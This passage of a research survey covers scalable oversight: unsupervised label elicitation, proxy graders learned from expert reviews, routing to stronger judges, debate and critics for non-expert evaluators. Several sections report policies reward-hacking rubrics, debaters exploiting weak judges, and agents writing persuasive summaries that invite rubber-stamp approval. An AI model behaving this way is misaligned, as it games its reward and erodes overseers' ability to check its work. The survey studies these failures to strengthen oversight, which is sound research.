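The gender task shows how ICM can outperform human evaluators. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five experienced readers had to pick the one by the man. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60 percent accurate, while ICM reached about 80 percent. A developer who had checked these readers only for consistency would have trusted them. Researchers could detect the errors because the bloggers had stated their gender.

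Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant's average score matched that of an assistant whose reward model was trained on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Another reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would rate them equally.

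In tests of the reward models themselves, those trained with ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat those trained on 512 human labels by 15.2 percent on average with Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. This is a fair comparison for a developer who has plenty of outputs and few evaluators. But when trained on 5,000 human labels, the Sonnet reward model beat the ICM one. On two difficult test sets where most reward models were close to guessing, it reached 66 percent.

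Wen and colleagues designed another task to make ICM fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the poems or the instructions indicated this preference.

The method has also worked on moral questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) found that training on ICM labels matched training on human labels for most types of moral judgement. The method did worst on utilitarian comparisons, where accuracy with one small model rose only from 52 to 60 percent, compared with 65 to 86 percent for everyday moral judgements. The benchmarks define the right answer largely by what ordinary people agreed on, so the result shows that models can reproduce common moral opinion, not that the method would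 find a correct answer that most people reject.

### How much of the gain comes from the algorithm

Much simpler methods do nearly as well. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This alone closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the examples must have helped by clarifying the task and the answer format.

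They then had the model label some examples, removed contradictions and used the results as examples for the next round. This recovered 83 to 100 percent of the gap. When they ran the published ICM code on the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples, and others had similar trouble.

The result on common misconceptions is also weaker than it looks, because the consistency rule for that dataset used the answer key to decide which responses had to receive the same label. If the model was confident about one response, the rule could therefore give it the right label for the others.

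Training on correct labels outperformed the simple unsupervised methods when the training set was larger. Going from 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised accuracy with correct labels by around 10 percentage points, while the unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve and sometimes collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger runs probably taught the models something new. Labels that a model produces from its existing knowledge can't teach it much that is new.

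### Three conditions that break unsupervised methods

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks are too convenient. They tested prompting methods, including the repeated self-labelling just described, and linear probes, which use a direction in a model's internal activations to separate true claims from false ones. They did not test ICM itself or methods that fine-tune the model.

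First, truth is usually the most prominent difference between the examples, which helps the methods. Canavan and colleagues added a note to math problems saying that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Changing a less prominent feature, the tense of a solution, lowered it by less than 2 points for most methods. Almost every method sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about their factual correctness.

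Benchmarks also tend to contain similar numbers of true and false claims, while in safety work nearly all examples may be harmless. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, of which either 99 or 100 percent were safe during training, and measured how often a method scored a safe sequence above a malicious one. Guessing gives 50 percent, and methods that used no labels reached at most 75 percent. The best result, 87 percent, came from a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model. The probe was trained with labels on an unrelated and very easy task, judging whether one number is larger than another. The same approach reached only 67 percent with an 8-billion-parameter model.

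Finally, some questions have no clear answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements and checked whether the methods were less confident about the value judgements. They measured the share of the variation in truth scores that came from the mathematics problems. A share of 50 percent would mean equal confidence in both. No method that lacked correct labels for the task reached 60 percent, not even those that were good at the mathematics.

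Training on easy labelled examples and hard unlabelled ones together helped in some cases, as did combining many probes, but neither was reliable. The mixed-data experiments are some evidence that not just any expert labels will fix the problem, since labels from a very different task may not identify the right feature. These failures are dangerous because the labels remain coherent, and without correct answers the developer sees no sign that they track political leaning or agreement with a character.

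### What even a few expert labels add

A developer needs expert labels on the actual task to link the model's coherent pattern to what they want. The linear probes, for example, can find a direction that separates true from false without showing which end is true. Canavan and colleagues picked the end that scored better against the correct answers, and a developer could do the same with a handful of expert labels.

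A few expert labels can be enough to decide between rival patterns. Suppose one set of automatic labels seems to follow accuracy and another political leaning. The developer can ask an expert to label cases on which the two sets disagree. If the expert is right 80 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of seven expert labels will match the accurate set 97 percent of the time. Seven labels would be far too few to train a model from scratch, but here the developer only needs them to choose between two patterns that the model has already found.

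Expert labels can also show whether a method has failed. The developer in the running example set aside 50 random comparisons for testing. These are too few to compare two good methods, but a set of that size would probably have revealed the collapse from 75 to 46 percent in time to stop the search. The set will gradually become less trustworthy if the developer keeps using it to choose between methods.

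Random checks help less with rare failures. If 1 percent of command sequences are malicious, a random sample of 50 has a 61 percent chance of containing no malicious ones. Experts would do better to spend some of their time finding or writing malicious examples. Experts can also mark questions that have no clear answer, which is impossible in a method that must label every claim true or false.

None of this works if the experts share the blind spot. An expert who also favours the confident answer will confirm the wrong pattern and make the developer more certain of it. In that case, a few labels on easier questions with known answers are more useful than many on the hard ones.

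Expert labels can also supply a preference that coherence cannot reveal. The model in the poem experiment could surely recognise the word "sun", so a few dozen labelled pairs would probably have been enough to show that the preference depended on it. But a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, and an expert who can explain a judgement in writing could have conveyed the same preference in one sentence.

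## Training a model to grade in the expert's place

An expert who has spent an hour on an output can say much more about it than whether it is better than another. If the developer asks for a written review instead of just a preference, a proxy grader can learn from the expert's reasons and then score the outputs the expert has no time to read.

### What a written review adds

A pairwise comparison carries at most one bit of information, and *Feedback Descent* (2025) points out that it leaves out why one answer is better and how to improve the other. Evaluators can easily add a short explanation while they judge. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes written feedback as richer than a score and easier to collect than a complete demonstration.

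Suppose an expert scores a medical summary 20 out of 100 because it states a dose ten times too high. The score alone could equally reflect an objection to the summary's length or tone, and the developer would need many more scores to tell which was the reason. One sentence from the expert about the dose makes the reason clear, as long as the grader can recognise a wrong dose in other summaries.

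Experts can also write their standards as a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) argues that expert rubrics are efficient training signals partly because they give partial credit. An answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria scores clearly higher than one that meets 15. The evidence for this efficiency is only suggestive, because the comparison involved different models and training methods.

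### Two tasks with a model as the expert

Ye and Benton ran the most direct test of proxy graders that learn from reviews. In one task, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output, then scored the output from 0 to 100. The proxy grader started as the same model that did the task, so it was much weaker than the expert.

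The performance gap is again the gain from training directly on the expert's scores, which was 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. For comparison, Ye and Benton trained against an untuned grader, which had the expert's instructions but none of the expert's reviews.

The first group of methods changed only the grader's prompt. With rubrics, the loop worked as follows.

1. The policy writes new outputs, and the expert reviews a sample of them.
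2. A strong model compares the expert's reviews of ten outputs with the grader's own reviews and writes a rubric to correct the differences.
3. After repeating step 2 to get 20 rubrics (10 for research plans), the developer keeps the three that agree best with the expert on 800 other outputs (960 for plans).
4. The policy trains for 50 steps on the combined scores from those three rubrics.
5. The expert scores 100 new outputs. If the average has dropped by a standard deviation or more since the last check, the loop returns to step 1. Otherwise it returns to step 4.

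The frequent checks are there because over-optimization proved difficult to reverse once it had happened.

The second group of methods fine-tuned the grader to write reviews like the expert's. The expert first reviewed a large batch of outputs. The policy then trained for a fixed number of steps, between 250 and 800, before the expert reviewed a new batch. These graders stayed reliable enough that Ye and Benton could update them on a schedule instead of monitoring them for decline.

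### Results

| Method | Stories: expert samples | Stories: gap recovered | Plans: expert samples | Plans: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned grader | only to decide when to stop | 8% | only to decide when to stop | 39% |
| Rubrics | about 3,000 | up to 35% | roughly 3,000 | about 35% |
| Example reviews for each prompt | about 5,000 | about 35% | not stated | no improvement |
| Fine-tuning, smallest version | 3,000, plus 1,500 per update | about 80% | 3,000, plus 1,500 per update | 100% |
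| Fine-tuning, largest version | 20,000, plus 10,000 per update | 100% | 6,000, plus 3,000 per update | 100% |
| Expert scores every output | about 100,000 | 100% | about 100,000 | 100% |

Rubrics helped with stories, but nearly all the improvement came in the first round. With later rubrics, almost every story scored high, so the policy had little to learn from. For research plans, rubrics did no better than the untuned grader. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable grader may gain less from explicit guidance.

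Giving the grader the same five complete expert reviews as examples for every prompt mostly failed in both tasks. Some graders prompted this way agreed well with the expert at the start, but the policy over-optimized against them faster than against rubrics. Choosing separate examples for each story topic worked better but required more expert reviews.

It made no difference which outputs the expert reviewed for these prompts. Ye and Benton compared random selection with picking the outputs on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, and with picking those on which the grader and the expert disagreed most. Neither alternative improved the grader's agreement with the expert, and agreement varied more between two prompts written from the same reviews than between selection methods. This matches the weak results for active selection with pairwise comparisons, though Ye and Benton did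 not test fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning was much more effective, and it worked as well with the expert's critiques alone as with critiques and scores together. To train on critiques alone, Ye and Benton had the grader write its own review with the expert's critique in its prompt, then fine-tuned it to produce similar reviews without the critique. Training without scores is convenient for human experts who find it easier to explain a judgement than to put a number on it.

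Training a grader only on scores did not work. With as many samples as the largest fine-tuning run, it was over-optimized within 200 steps after every update. This is the best evidence that the written part of a review matters, but the graders differed in more than their training data. The others wrote a critique before scoring, while this one predicted the score directly, so some of the difference may come from the extra reasoning.

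The timing of reviews mattered too. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the original story-writing policy, graders that had learned from the second or third round of reviews recovered the full gap. The first-round grader, which had learned only from reviews of the untrained policy's stories, did not. A developer therefore has to save some reviews for outputs the policy produces later in training.

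### Where the reviews went

Very little of the expert's work in the prompt-based runs went into teaching the graders. Writing a rubric took ten reviews, while measuring how well the candidate rubrics agreed with the expert took 800, not counting the repeated checks for over-optimization.

The 400 one-hour reviews in the running example would cover only half of one such measurement. The rubric run for stories used more than seven times as many. With three updates, the smallest fine-tuning run would need 7,500 reviews, or nearly four years of full-time work for one specialist. The developer can't count on even a small benefit from fine-tuning on 400 reviews, because fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a small batch made it agree with the expert less than before, and agreement improved only with thousands of reviews.

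A developer with 400 reviews could skip the search for the best rubric, write one from ten reviews and save the rest for checks. Each check could also be smaller. If scores vary by about 10 points between outputs, comparing two checks of 25 reviews each would reliably reveal a drop of about 6 points. Checks of this size could protect most of the 14-point gain that rubrics produced for stories, but a 6-point drop would erase roughly the whole gain for research plans.

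The main limit of these results is that a stronger model played the expert. It could write thousands of long critiques fairly consistently, and its repeated scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points. Human specialists would probably write less and vary more, and they may rely on knowledge that the grader lacks. In the research task, the expert and the grader were also models from the same company, which may have made the expert's judgement easier to imitate. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences in results are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

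### Testing a grader before training on it

To measure agreement, Ye and Benton used the advantage correlation. An output's advantage is its score minus the average score of all outputs for the same prompt. For each prompt, the developer correlates the expert's advantages with the grader's, then averages the results:

ρ = average over prompts of [mean(A_expert · A_grader) / (σ(A_expert) · σ(A_grader))]

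Here σ is the standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes disagreements that don't affect training, such as when a grader gives every story about dragons 10 points too many.

The measure has a simple justification. In a small training step, an output's probability rises roughly in proportion to its advantage according to the grader. The expert's average score then changes by about

η · average(R_expert · A_grader)

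where η is the size of the step and R_expert is the expert's score. If outputs that the grader favours also tend to score well with the expert, the expert's average should rise.

This holds for one small step, but training takes many. Suppose the expert gives six answers scores of 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 45. The grader gives the same scores except for the sixth answer, which it scores 75. The correlation is 0.72, which looks good. If training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(k·score), the expert's average first rises from 49 to about 55 as k grows. It then falls towards 45, because the sixth answer takes up more and more of the probability.

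Ye and Benton also found that estimates based on single steps mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. They suggest that losses can be much more sudden than gains, for instance when stories become incoherent or far too long. The correlation also fell during training, and faster for graders that were easier to exploit. A higher starting correlation was still a useful reason to choose one rubric over another, but a poor basis for comparing different kinds of grader, as the failure of the example reviews showed.

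It also takes many samples to measure. Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 for a precise estimate. With 100 independent samples, the standard error would be about 0.1, as large as the typical difference between their candidate prompts.

### What a rubric leaves out

A developer can reduce the number of checks with a signal that needs no expert. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable the same answers were without the rubric. The difference in average log-probability shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In four training runs on medical and science questions, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the point where a panel of three stronger models rated the policy best.

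But the signal measures how well the policy satisfies the rubric, and a rubric can be wrong or incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these problems from the grader's own mistakes. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training on medical tasks. A common mistake was to credit an answer that contained only one of the two things a criterion required. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

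The stronger grader did not solve the second problem. Models judging with the rubrics preferred the trained medical policy to the original on 85.8 percent of prompts, but when the same models judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9 percent was for penalising errors or unwanted content.

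An expert with time for only one rubric should therefore describe bad answers as well as good ones, then revise the rubric after reading the trained policy's answers. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed both changes but did not test them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores all answers to a prompt on the same random selection of criteria, so that the policy can't learn a template that satisfies a fixed list. This makes the existing criteria harder to exploit but doesn't add any that the rubric is missing.

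### Routing uncertain cases to a better judge

A developer can let an inexpensive grader handle the cases on which it is confident and pass the rest to a better judge, instead of teaching it to imitate the expert. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 6,800 human comparisons and sent the pairs on which it was uncertain to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

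Their measure of uncertainty estimates how far a pair is from the training data. This separates unfamiliar pairs, where a better judge can help, from familiar pairs on which people disagree. The table shows percent accuracy on two standard tests of reward models.

| Test | Cheap model alone | Share of pairs sent to the judge | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
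| RewardBench | 87.3 | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 68.0 | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 | 88.1 |

Routing also slightly improved the trained policy. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended questions, the policy's win rate was 28.1 percent without the judge, 28.5 percent with random routing and 29.8 percent with routing by uncertainty, which sent about 18 percent of pairs to the judge.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that comes closer to matching the better of its two judges. JEV is a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text, at less than 1 percent of the price of GPT-6 Astra. When neither verdict's probability reached 0.9, Li and colleagues sent the pair to GPT-6. They sent 31 percent of 1,610 test pairs, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41 percent of the cost. On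 two new sets of harder questions, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but only after sending it 74 percent of the pairs.

Both systems rely on a better judge that is available for a large share of cases. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators, but 400 reviews cover only 0.4 percent of the outputs in the running example. On RewardBench, routing 1.9 percent of pairs raised accuracy by 0.7 points. With so few experts, the corrections alone will barely change the average, so the developer would also need to train the cheap model on them. Choosing the confidence threshold also takes expert labels. Li and colleagues recommend about 100 from the same task, which would use half the budget at two hours per comparison.

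Confidence is an imperfect signal for routing, because a grader may be unsure about two answers that are almost equally good, even though an expert's verdict would change little. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested routing when a judge picks the best of several answers. Routing by the gap between the judge's scores captured 5 percent of the benefit of ideal routing. Asking the judge for a range around each score, and routing the cases with the widest ranges, captured 26 percent.

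### Confident errors

Routing cannot correct an error the first grader makes confidently, because the case never reaches the better judge. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted these errors in a model that gives a quick verdict and reasons at length only when its confidence is low. The model kept 5,687 of its 14,632 quick verdicts without further reasoning, and 214 of those were wrong. Longer reasoning would have corrected only 64 of these errors.

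The other 150 raise a further difficulty, because a better judge may make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gave three language models 84 cases from among JEV's most confident errors in rating texts. The models repeated JEV's answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, sending JEV's uncertain cases to these models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Some of the "errors" may be matters of taste, since the human raters had disagreed on most of them.

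This result conflicts less with Li and colleagues' than it seems to. Their largest gains over JEV alone came on questions in mathematics, coding and logic, where a judge that reasons can work out the answer. GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors on one set of these questions. Rao and Callison-Burch mostly studied ratings of essays and conversations, which are closer to the work that developers need experts to judge.

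Li and colleagues also found that misleading style produces confident errors. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, JEV's error rate was 1.5 percent when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9 percent when the worse answer was. On general answers with no reference text to check against, JEV's accuracy at detecting false claims was close to chance, yet its average confidence was 0.91, and no confidence threshold would have helped.

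Training can make all of this worse, because the policy may learn to write elaborate wrong answers. It will then produce more of the cases on which the grader is confidently mistaken, and fewer of them will reach the expert. Adding more graders is not a reliable defence. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), models trained on related data can share the errors that training exploits, and averaging their scores does not remove these errors.

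The developer therefore also has to send the expert a random sample of the confident cases. At the error rate in Wu and colleagues' accepted verdicts, about 3.8 percent, a sample of 50 has an 85 percent chance of containing at least one error. The developer can use the expert's review of that error in the next rubric or round of fine-tuning, and can use the sample's rough error rate to correct the grader's results statistically.

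## AI assistance for non-expert evaluators

A developer can have non-experts, or a weaker model, do the judging with help from a capable AI system, instead of replacing the expert with a proxy grader. The help is useful if it lets evaluators correctly judge what they could not judge alone. Higher accuracy doesn't prove this, because an evaluator who accepts everything a better-informed AI system tells them also becomes more accurate. Such an evaluator only repeats the AI system's verdict, including its errors.

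### Four kinds of help

The simplest kind of help is an assistant that the evaluator can question. It supplies missing facts, and the evaluator can look for contradictions by asking about the same point in different ways.

A critic is a model that points out flaws in an output. Checking a specific claim, such as "this program fails on an empty list", usually takes less time and skill than searching the whole program for flaws. A good critique can therefore reveal a difference in quality that the evaluator would have missed.

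*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. The idea is that each model exposes the other's errors, and that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

An evaluator can also split a large judgement into small choices. Someone who can't assess a fifty-page software plan may still know which of three login methods they want. This approach depends on whether the system asks about the right choices and combines the answers correctly.

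### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues tested the first kind of help in 2022. People answered multiple-choice questions from specialised exams or, under a five-minute limit, questions about a 5,000-word story. They could consult a 52-billion-parameter chat model however they liked. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57 | 49 |
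| Model alone, best result | 66 | 67 |
| People with the model | 75 | 77 |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78 | 86 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90 | 94 |

Individuals using the model closed about 40 percent of the gap between the model and the experts on exam questions, and 37 percent on the reading task. Their confidence also rose, from 54 to 80 percent on exam questions, where it ended slightly above their accuracy. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent on 84 exam questions, but only 81 percent of those answers were right.

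The results cover only eight people, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one unusually strong participant from each group of five. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn when to trust the model, but a developer who lacks the answers can't give that feedback.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam data in *Confirmation bias* and found that people were less often right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that part of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows. However, harder questions may have led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern, and the pattern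 did not appear in the reading task.

### Confirmation bias in assisted judging

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, subjects few participants were likely to know much about. Participants knew that the AI system was usually but not always right. It was right on 75 percent of the questions.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to a chat model. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have done better by always accepting the model's initial answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This half was not significantly more or less accurate overall, but did better on the questions that the model got wrong, which are the cases in which oversight matters. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs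 repeating.

People overruled a wrong initial answer 72 times. In 40 of those cases, they caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. Neither of these would help people correct a model that is consistently wrong.

The second experiment gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received an AI-written list of points to check. Accuracy was 73 percent with the list and 74 percent without it. Ten other people who used only web search averaged 73 percent, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers.

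Doing research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. It happened even though the freelancers had recorded their own view before seeing GPT-4's, and some earned $15 for every correct answer. They spent roughly 1,700 hours on research in total but were no more accurate than GPT-4. Better guidance might have helped, since experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggested checks were likely to be useful.

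### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared people with an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, while people averaged 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to about 60 percent, and people did better. The researchers therefore tried nine ways of helping people judge those sentences.

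Showing people the AI system's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of assistance that significantly improved their overall accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. When the hidden verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71 to 79 percent, and when it was wrong, accuracy didn't fall. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85 percent when the verdict was right, but made people less accurate than they were without assistance when it was wrong. Showing people an argument for each verdict avoided this harm but didn't help either.

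Accepting the AI verdict on confident cases and deciding the other 280 by a majority vote of people who had the quotations gave 91.3 percent accuracy overall, compared with 89.3 percent when the people were unaided. This is good evidence that assistance can help people catch errors the AI system would have made alone.

In a later round, after people had gained experience, the quotations no longer helped. Their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7 percent, and showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than working alone. A developer who tests assistance only once, on beginners, may therefore keep using it after it has become harmful.

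### Debates with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

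Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 51 to 49 percent. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but accuracy started below chance, so a debate that left everyone unsure would also have raised it, to 50 percent. The reported percentages correspond to 92 people, which gives the 58 percent figure a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. Groups did better, reaching 65 percent when the researchers weighted each person's vote by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

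### Weaker models as judges

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to AI judges. Accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent for GPT-5.2, fell from 85 to 79 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 (which could be chance), and fell from 72 to 48 percent for the small model Gemma-3-4B. Success with human judges is therefore weak evidence that debate will work with an AI judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak judge produce better training labels. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a critic also read the solution and said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

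The table reports macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Strong model and its judge | Change in score with a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
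| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without testing it. Five pairs are too few to show which condition matters more. The first gain also depended on the prompt's wording, falling to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

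In the three successful pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This is useful for training because rewarding wrong answers can lead to over-optimization. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added no measurable improvement, so a single critique can replace a full debate and uses fewer resources. Elasky and colleagues did not train a policy on the labels. Carro and colleagues cite later work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training with a weak judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

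The gap in ability between the judge and the model it oversees may matter more than the oversight format. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues measured this gap with Elo ratings, the system used to compare chess players, in four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, finding hidden backdoors in code, and a wargame. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but success declined in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

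Recchia and colleagues question the debate result. Stronger judges were right more often, but the questions didn't get harder, so those judges may have known more of the answers already. To show that debate itself helps, researchers would need to make the questions harder as the judges improve.

### Critics that invent problems

Earlier studies found that AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the critics also report flaws that don't exist. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which reviews code, outperformed individual people, but according to Jain and colleagues, people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics invented problems less often and more often approved wrong solutions.

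False alarms take up the time that a critic is supposed to save. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs contain an error, and a critic flags 8 of them along with 18 of the 90 correct ones. If checking each flag takes 15 minutes, the evaluator finds 8 errors in 6.5 hours, whereas spending an hour reviewing each output would take 100 hours. But if only one output in 100 contains an error, the same critic raises about 20 false alarms and catches at most one error. The calculation assumes that the evaluator can recognise an invented flaw, which a non-expert often can't.

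Giving everyone the same critique can also make their judgements less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people scored a conference paper after reading a shared AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This trial is too small to establish an effect, but if a shared critique does make scores more similar, agreement among evaluators is weaker evidence that the scores are right.

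### Guiding a model through small choices

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied the fourth kind of help to planning websites. Their system breaks a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" into a tree of decisions. For each decision, the user selects or ranks options, or answers "don't know" or "don't care". The system updates the remaining questions after each decision and finally writes a detailed requirements document.

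The researchers tested it on 37 websites with simulated users and measured the share of the intended requirements that each document met. With GPT-5, the share rose from 50 percent in ordinary conversation to 67 percent, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it rose from 36 to 55 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share reached 62 percent, only 2 points more than Claude Code achieved without asking the user anything.

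One real person also tried the system on 10 cases, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how much most users would benefit. The simulated users also had the complete list of intended requirements, so the test measured how well the system drew out existing preferences, not whether users could, for example, detect a security flaw. A non-expert can answer "don't know" to a question about security, but the decision then passes back to the model they are supposed to oversee. Zhou and colleagues also warn that an early misunderstanding can spread through later choices.

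### Approval fatigue

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that users who must keep approving an AI agent's actions stop paying close attention, which it calls approval fatigue. Over longer periods, people may also lose the skills they need to notice mistakes, because the agent now does the work that kept them in practice. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that operators become less prepared for the rare cases that still need a person as machines do more of the work.

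Training could make the problem worse if developers treat each approval as a sign of success, because agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that encourage people to approve without checking. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a plausible risk but do not measure it. Their evidence comes mainly from other kinds of automation, early studies of AI users, and developers' accounts of their own work.

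They answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** Mitchell and colleagues reply that evaluating a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They agree that these help, but tired users may not read them, and a wrong explanation can mislead.
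- **Better-aligned systems will need less oversight.** They reply that training on human preferences can't ensure this if the people giving the preferences have stopped looking carefully.

Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers became more accurate with practice, so repeated judging doesn't always reduce skill. But they worked in sessions of a few hours at most and did much of the research themselves, unlike an evaluator who spends all day clicking "approve".

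Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks, grouping related actions into one review, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study recorded their views first and still became too confident, so a developer shouldn't rely on this step alone.

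### Cheaper, better or only more confident

Human judges improved most clearly when they were shown evidence without a verdict. By the measure used earlier for noisy labels, raising accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 percent makes each judgement worth about 46 percent more, so the help is worthwhile if it increases the time per judgement by less than that. The freelancers' online research is the clearest case of help that made judges more confident but no more accurate.

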